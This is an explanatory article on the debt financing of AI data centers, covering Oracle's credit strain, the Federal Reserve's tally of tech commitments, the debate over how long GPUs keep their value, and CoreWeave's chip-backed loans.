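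### Oracle has less room

Oracle is much larger than CoreWeave but has the weakest credit of the hyperscalers. In February 2026 S&P rated it BBB and Moody's rated it Baa2, the equivalent grade. That is five steps below Meta and two steps above junk, which many funds are not allowed to hold.

Oracle has also been spending far more than it earns. Its quarterly filing for November 2025 showed about $108 billion of debt and $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers. Free cash flow over the previous twelve months was about minus $13 billion. Spending then rose further, and according to *The AI infrastructure financing loop*, capital expenditure reached $55.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, above the $50 billion management had forecast. In the last quarter of that year it was $15.9 billion, or 83% of revenue.

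Much of this construction is for OpenAI, whose contract with Oracle averages about $60 billion a year from 2027. Oracle's revenue was running at about $77 billion a year in the spring, so OpenAI could soon account for a large part of its sales. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, which would not cover the contract even if OpenAI had no other expenses. Oracle therefore depends on OpenAI growing quickly or continuing to raise money. Meta, by contrast, can pay the rent at Hyperion from its advertising business even if its AI products disappoint.

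The strain became visible on September 24, 2026, when news broke that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a planned campus in New Mexico. Force majeure is a contract term for events beyond a party's control. New Mexico's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans that summer, delaying the project. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, explains that the notice reserved Oracle's right to postpone payments but did not cancel the lease.

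The price of credit default swaps on Oracle's debt rose that day in response. Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. If such a bond pays 6% interest, a buyer at that price earns about 8% a year, which is roughly what Oracle would have to offer on a similar new bond. Some of the discount reflects higher government bond yields, which push down the price of all long-term bonds. Investors also demanded more interest on debt for other data centers where Oracle is to be the tenant, though the increase partly reversed before the end of the day.

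Oracle replied that Project Jupiter remained on schedule. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets took the notice as a sign that Oracle had become more worried about the project. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, was more sympathetic because no company wants to pay rent on a data center that hasn't been built yet.

Owen's point is reassuring for Oracle's bondholders but not for the developer's lenders. About 20 banks had provided some $18 billion for the campus in 2025, partly because of Oracle's lease. If Oracle pays later, the developer has less money to repay them on time. At Hyperion, Meta took on the risk of delays itself, which is one reason its vehicle could borrow so much.

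### What the Federal Reserve counted

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its first close look at data center debt in its regular financial stability report. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. More than $1.1 trillion of public debt was outstanding, and the Fed could not say how much private credit there was on top of that.

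The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle do not record as debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected their recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

The Fed cautioned that the $3 trillion is undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. In an undiscounted total, a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $11.5 billion today. The total also includes guarantees at their maximum, even though the companies may never have to pay them.

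Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the figure from the seven companies' filings and arrived at $3.18 trillion:

| Commitment | Amount | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Most of the $3 trillion is orders for things like chips and energy. A company that orders chips for next year has made a binding promise, but it hasn't borrowed anything and will get the chips in return. Guarantees like the one Meta gave at Hyperion make up only about 4% of the total, or about 7% with the guarantee Nvidia signed for OpenAI's Ohio campus in August. Adding the whole $3 trillion to the companies' debt would therefore overstate what they owe.

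The commitments still matter, because developers and suppliers borrow against them. If demand for AI falls, the seven companies will have to keep paying for capacity they don't need, or their partners will have trouble repaying loans. The Fed's economists concluded that the largest technology firms could lose much more in a downturn than their recorded liabilities suggest.

Lenders would also take losses. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data center developers, AI-related SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities. Much of that exposure would probably survive an AI bust, since utilities have many other customers. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt. Barr warned that it is hard to know where the risk is, which can worsen a selloff because investors don't know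 which holdings are safe.

### Strain without a default

The bond market weakened in the autumn of 2026 even though no large borrower had missed a payment. On October 30, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative while keeping the rating at AA-. A negative outlook means that S&P may cut the rating within about two years. S&P expected Meta's capital expenditure to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). It also doubted that Meta could make as much money from AI as its peers. Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026).

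The agency thought Meta's debt could exceed one year of earnings in 2027, up from about a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025. Even so, a one-step downgrade would leave Meta far above junk.

But S&P also changed its outlook on Beignet and on Sopaipilla, a second vehicle that had sold about $12.5 billion of bonds for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds run by BlackRock own 80% of that campus and Meta owns the rest. An investor who bought both bonds to spread the risk across two states and two sets of owners was still relying on Meta's promises for both.

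Bondholders can lose money even if Meta pays in full, because the bonds' price falls when investors demand a higher yield. When the yield on Beignet's bonds fell by 0.9 points after the sale, their price rose by about 10%. If nervous investors demanded one point more, the price would fall by roughly 10%, a loss of about $3 billion across the whole issue. Funds that have to report the value of their holdings would show the loss right away, and some might become more reluctant to buy the next deal.

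PIMCO reduced its exposure before prices fell. By late October it had sold about half of its Hyperion bonds and half of a $10 billion investment in debt for an Oracle data center, according to Schmedders. It may have sold just to take profits, but it has also written that nobody knows which parts of the AI industry will earn enough to justify their debts. The sales took no money from Hyperion, because Beignet already had the cash and other investors bought the bonds. They matter more for future projects, which need other investors to buy debt on the scale that PIMCO once did.

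In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate. The European Central Bank sounded more concerned in November. According to Schmedders, it warned that AI debt is tying parts of the financial system together, so a loss of confidence could hit several investments at once and make new projects harder to finance. A large customer might set this off just by cutting its spending plans, even if it didn't default.

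### Dearer, but still available

So far, the main effect on new borrowing has been higher interest rates, and the increase is mostly unrelated to AI. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, notes that yields on American government bonds had risen markedly since the spring. The extra interest that investors demand from companies had barely changed for those with good credit and had risen only slightly for riskier ones. Both remained below their long-run medians. However, those figures cover all companies, and Schmedders attributes the fall in the price of AI bonds to the large volume of new ones.

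Oracle has had a harder time than the average borrower. But an extra two percentage points of interest probably wouldn't stop it from building, because the added interest would still cost much less than replacing the chips.

The clearest delay, at Project Jupiter, began with a land permit, long after the banks had agreed to lend. There is no comparable public case of lenders refusing to finance a large hyperscaler-backed project. This is weaker evidence that credit is available than it seems, because developers seldom announce that a bank has turned them down, and some may never have asked for a loan.

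Companies without such backing are more exposed, as OpenAI's trouble completing its latest funding round suggests. Business development companies, funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses and hold some of the riskier data center debt, were limiting withdrawals and paying out more to departing investors than they took in. If that continues, they will have less to lend to developers and neoclouds, whatever interest rate those borrowers offer.

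## How long AI chips keep their value

Anyone who lends against AI chips or owns shares in a company that buys them needs the chips to earn money for several years. Critics say companies spread the chips' cost over too many years, which makes their profits look larger than they are.

### Spreading the cost

A company that buys a chip doesn't count the whole price as an expense right away. It spreads the cost over the chip's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the chip. The straight-line method charges the same amount each year:

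Yearly depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

Suppose a company buys $12 billion of chips one year, $24 billion the next and $48 billion the year after. It expects no resale value and records a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. If it spreads the cost evenly over six years, depreciation in the third year is $2 billion for the first batch, $4 billion for the second and $8 billion for the third, or $14 billion in total. If it uses a three-year life instead, that year's total is $28 billion.

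| Year | Purchases ($bn) | Charge over six years ($bn) | Charge over three years ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 48 | 14 | 28 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 84 | 84 | 84 |

If the company earned $40 billion before depreciation in the third year, it would report a profit of $26 billion on the longer schedule and $12 billion on the shorter one. The total charge for each chip is the same on both schedules, and only the timing differs. The gap in profit widens while purchases grow and reverses some time after they stop. A company that overestimates how long its chips will last will therefore report too much profit during a boom and too little afterwards.

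### Burry's argument

In November 2025, Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued on X that hyperscalers understate the depreciation of their AI chips, a practice he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Nvidia now releases new chips every year or so, and Burry argued that older ones lose their value within two to three years, while the hyperscalers assume useful lives of five to six. He concluded that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*, he estimated that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

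Burry's post did not include the calculation for these results, but the total is easy to check roughly. If the hyperscalers spend two-thirds of their $800 billion of 2026 capital expenditure on computing equipment, they will buy about $533 billion of it. Annual depreciation on that equipment would be $89 billion if it is spread over six years and $178 billion if it is spread over three. By the end of 2028, the difference for that one year's purchases would total about $267 billion. So if chips last three years, Burry's figure is too low, mostly because companies have spent so much since he made it. His conclusion depends almost entirely on how quickly older chips lose value.

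Burry had money at stake, because he had disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir, according to DIY Investor (2025). He deregistered his investment firm that week, which ended its public disclosures, according to Roytburg's *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (2025). He now sells a newsletter. By late November 2026 he held mostly stocks he expected to rise, though he was still urging followers to read a warning about AI debt, according to Ehsan's *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long* (2026).

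### What the companies changed

Burry is right that companies lengthened their depreciation schedules. Cooper (2026) found in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that all five hyperscalers had done so, most more than once.

| Company | Useful life of servers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 5 in 2022, 6 in 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 3 to 4 years in 2021, 6 in 2023 |
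| Microsoft | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 6 in 2022 |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years until 2024, 5.5 for most equipment since 2025 |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years in 2022, 6 in 2024 |

Amazon said it reversed course and shortened its depreciation schedule because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. The change raised its depreciation by $889 million and cut its net income by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. Amazon also recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early. Meta lengthened its schedule in the same month that Amazon made the change.

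The accounting writer Olga Usvyatsky (2025) noted in *Depreciation of GPUs* that most of the extensions date from when data centers ran mainly on ordinary processors. Companies probably set a six-year life for servers in general and kept it as AI chips became a larger share of their purchases. She expected companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon in shortening them. As of June 2026, Amazon was still the only one of the four largest to have done so, according to 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, a Chinese article on the costs of the buildout. By then the four companies' depreciation had nearly doubled in two years to about $116 billion a year.

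### When chips stop working

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, while its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, or when the owner could make better use of the space and power. The useful life in a company's accounts is a forecast of how long that company will use the chip, so two companies can reasonably choose different numbers for the same model.

AI chips seldom break within six years. Critics often cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and was interrupted 220 times in 54 days by faulty chips or their memory. If every interruption meant a dead chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and more than two-fifths within six years. But Zeoli (2026) explains in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

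Zeoli prefers data from Delta, a research cluster in Illinois, where operators replaced 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100s a year. At the higher rate, about 5% of chips would need replacing in six years. The H100 figure rests on only two replacements in 146 days, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Evidence from other clusters also suggests that few chips need replacing. Google kept renting out its P100 chips until nine years after their launch, and Zeoli says none of the old models he lists left the cloud because they had stopped working.

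These findings only partly answer Burry's argument, which was about what chips are worth, because a chip can run well for nine years but earn very little in most of them.

### What older chips earn

Rental prices are the best public evidence of a chip's economic life, and they seemed to support Burry when he wrote. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reported that H100 rents had fallen 64% from their peak, from $8 an hour to as little as $2.85. An index from the data company Silicon Data showed a smaller fall, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

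Then rents rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found H100 rental prices up 40% by the spring of 2026, when demand for Anthropic's models and for open models had used up most of the spare capacity. The *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, in which Sarı tracks posted prices at 75 providers, shows how different generations did between October 2024 and November 2026:

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
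|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 an hour | $5.45 an hour | +157% |
| Released 2020–2023 | $1.35 an hour | $1.60 an hour | +19% |
| Older models | $1.77 an hour | $1.06 an hour | −40% |

Each price is the median of that month's listings, and the mix of listings changes. The oldest chips cost more than the middle group in 2024, which suggests that the mix affects the median a lot. Even so, chips released from 2020 to 2023 clearly kept some value. Akash, a marketplace for computing power, listed the A100 at an average of $1.49 an hour in November 2026, six years after Nvidia released it, and the H100 at $2.73.

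An A100 draws up to 400 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling doubled that, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about 8 cents an hour. Space, staff and repairs add to the cost, but at a rental price of $1.49 an hour, most owners should still have good reason to keep the chip running. An owner who is short of power might replace it anyway, because a new chip earns more per watt.

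Older chips keep earning money partly because they can run models trained on newer chips. Training a leading model takes the fastest chips available, but answering many everyday requests doesn't. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that better software keeps even old hardware productive for longer. He was more cautious a year earlier, saying he didn't want to "get stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation" (quoted in *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*).

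Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, took the rents as evidence against Burry. That seems right for chips bought up to about 2022, but the rents come from a shortage. Richard Jarc, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, argued in 2025 that old chips stay in demand only because AI companies sell computing to users below cost. He put the chips' true economic life at one or two years. Rents since then make that figure hard to defend, but he could still be right that rents would fall sharply if investors stopped covering the AI companies' losses. Nobody will know until 2029 whether H100s bought in 2023 can earn enough for six years.

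Resale prices would be a more direct test, because a buyer has to consider all the rent a chip will earn. But accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts.

### The replies

Nvidia responded to Burry in a memo to Wall Street analysts that A100s still ran at high utilization and had "meaningful economic value", which justified depreciating chips over four to six years, according to *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*. Burry stood by his claims. Nvidia has an interest in defending longer schedules because it would sell fewer chips if customers expected them to last only three years. The low end of its range, four years, is shorter than the life any hyperscaler uses.

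CoreWeave depreciates its chips over six years and borrows against them, so it also has a financial interest in how long they keep their value. In August 2026 its lenders agreed to a loan that outlasts the customer contracts backing it, which CoreWeave (2026) called a sign of confidence in the chips' long-term value. On the other side, the fund manager Jim Morrow told Roytburg that Burry was "spot on". Morrow owned no technology stocks and would gain if their prices fell.

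Usvyatsky and Cooper, who have less at stake, both reject the charge of fraud. Usvyatsky explains that a useful life is an estimate that auditors have to accept and that companies revise as they learn more. The estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time.

Cooper adds that resale value narrows the gap in annual depreciation between shorter and longer schedules. If a company expects to use a $30,000 chip for six years and then sell it for $6,000, it records $4,000 of depreciation a year. If it instead expects to sell the chip after three years for $15,000, it records $5,000 a year, so halving the chip's life raises the annual expense by only a quarter. This requires a buyer willing to pay $15,000 for the used chip, and Burry doubts that older chips hold their value so well.

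Cooper's own concerns are about the accounting rules. International rules require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, but American rules don't. Suppose half the cost of a $12 billion installation is for parts that last three years and half is for parts that last nine. Depreciating everything over six years gives a charge of $2 billion a year, while separate schedules give about $2.7 billion in each of the first three years. A single schedule can therefore overstate early profits even when the average life is right.

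He also objects that companies apply a new estimate of how long chips last only to future years. This means investors would get bad news late and all at once. A company that spends $12 billion on chips and assumes they will last six years will have charged $4 billion after two. If it then decides that the chips will last only four years in total, it must charge the remaining $8 billion over the next two, doubling its yearly cost from $2 billion to $4 billion.

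Zeoli similarly argues that a chip earns most of its money early, so equal yearly depreciation charges are too low at first. If a chip's earnings fell by 20% a year, it would bring in two-thirds of its six-year total in the first three years, but the company would have recorded only half its cost as an expense. This is probably the best version of the critics' case, since it doesn't depend on chips being worthless after three years.

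### From accounts to cash

A company pays for a chip when it buys it, so shortening the depreciation schedule from six years to three doesn't change how much cash it has. The tax bill doesn't usually change either, because tax authorities have their own schedules. The company would report lower profits, and its share price might fall, but it could pay its debts as easily as before.

A fall in chip rents reduces both the cash that repays lenders and the value of their collateral. The clearest case is CoreWeave, which has seven loans that fund chips for particular customer contracts. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these loans, which cover 60% to 90% of the cost of the equipment. Cash from each deal goes to that deal's lenders first.

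Under two of the older loans, CoreWeave must repay quickly enough that expected cash from the contracts stays at 1.4 times the remaining payments. At that ratio, the contracts could bring in 29% less cash than expected before falling short of the payments. Both loans can also require faster repayment to keep the debt below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost, so the depreciation schedule can affect CoreWeave's cash flow.

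Most of CoreWeave's loans end no later than the customer contracts that back them, so customers' payments can cover the debt even if chip rents fall. The exception is the $2.6 billion loan from August 2026, which lasts about five years but is backed by contracts that average about three. Repayment in roughly the last two years therefore depends on the rents CoreWeave can charge then.

CoreWeave pays 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate on this loan. In May it had borrowed $3.1 billion at 4.5 points above the benchmark, with the same credit ratings but contracts that lasted as long as the debt. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) treats the extra point as the first market price for the risk that chips lose their value.

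That price is low. CoreWeave hasn't published the repayment schedule, but if it repaid a fifth of the loan each year, it would still owe $1.04 billion after three years. One extra point of interest would bring lenders about $78 million over the life of the loan, enough to cover an average loss of 7.5% on that $1.04 billion. Lenders who expected the chips to be nearly worthless after three years would have charged far more.

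The comparison is rough, because the two loans have different customers and market conditions may have changed between May and August. The lenders also have protection besides the chips. CoreWeave's parent company guarantees the loan, and Nvidia has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

Lenders seem to care more about who is renting the chips than about how long the chips keep their value. In early December CoreWeave borrowed another $4.35 billion for six years at only 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, even though its credit rating is junk. A contract with Meta backs the loan, and investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Some risk remains because CoreWeave's customers have to pay only if it delivers the capacity, as *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan* (Cape Fear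 Advisors, 2026) points out.

### Gartner's $3.5 trillion

If chips can't earn back what they cost, their owner eventually has to write them down, which means cutting their value in the accounts and recording the loss all at once. In October 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030.

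The estimate assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace, with nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Gartner calculates that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover this spending, its financing costs and a 12% return. It expects AI revenue of at most $3.6 trillion, with less than half going to companies that own much infrastructure. Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that if spending continues on this path, the amount exposed to impairment would pass $4 trillion by 2032, and owners would not reach a 12% return until the end of that year at the earliest.

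Gartner's revenue figure of $3.6 trillion over five years averages $720 billion a year, about six times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together, so Gartner isn't assuming that AI fails. The $3.5 trillion figure is not a forecast of losses, however, because companies would probably cut their spending if revenue fell that far short, and chips bought in 2029 or 2030 would still generate revenue for years after the period ends.

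A company that misses a 12% return doesn't have to write down its chips either. Rajgopal explains that American companies first compare an asset's book value with all the cash they expect from it, without discounting the cash that arrives in later years. If a group of chips has a book value of $10 billion and should bring in $11 billion, its owner writes off nothing, even if a buyer would pay only $8 billion. The accounts can therefore show no loss until long after an investment has turned out badly.

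Gartner is more worried about neoclouds than hyperscalers, which have other businesses to support them. It predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030, and it expects customers to spend just $66 billion renting AI computing infrastructure in 2027. CoreWeave alone has to repay about $11 billion of principal that year. It told investors in November that it would collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. That would help considerably, but customers who pay in advance will owe less later, when other loans come due.
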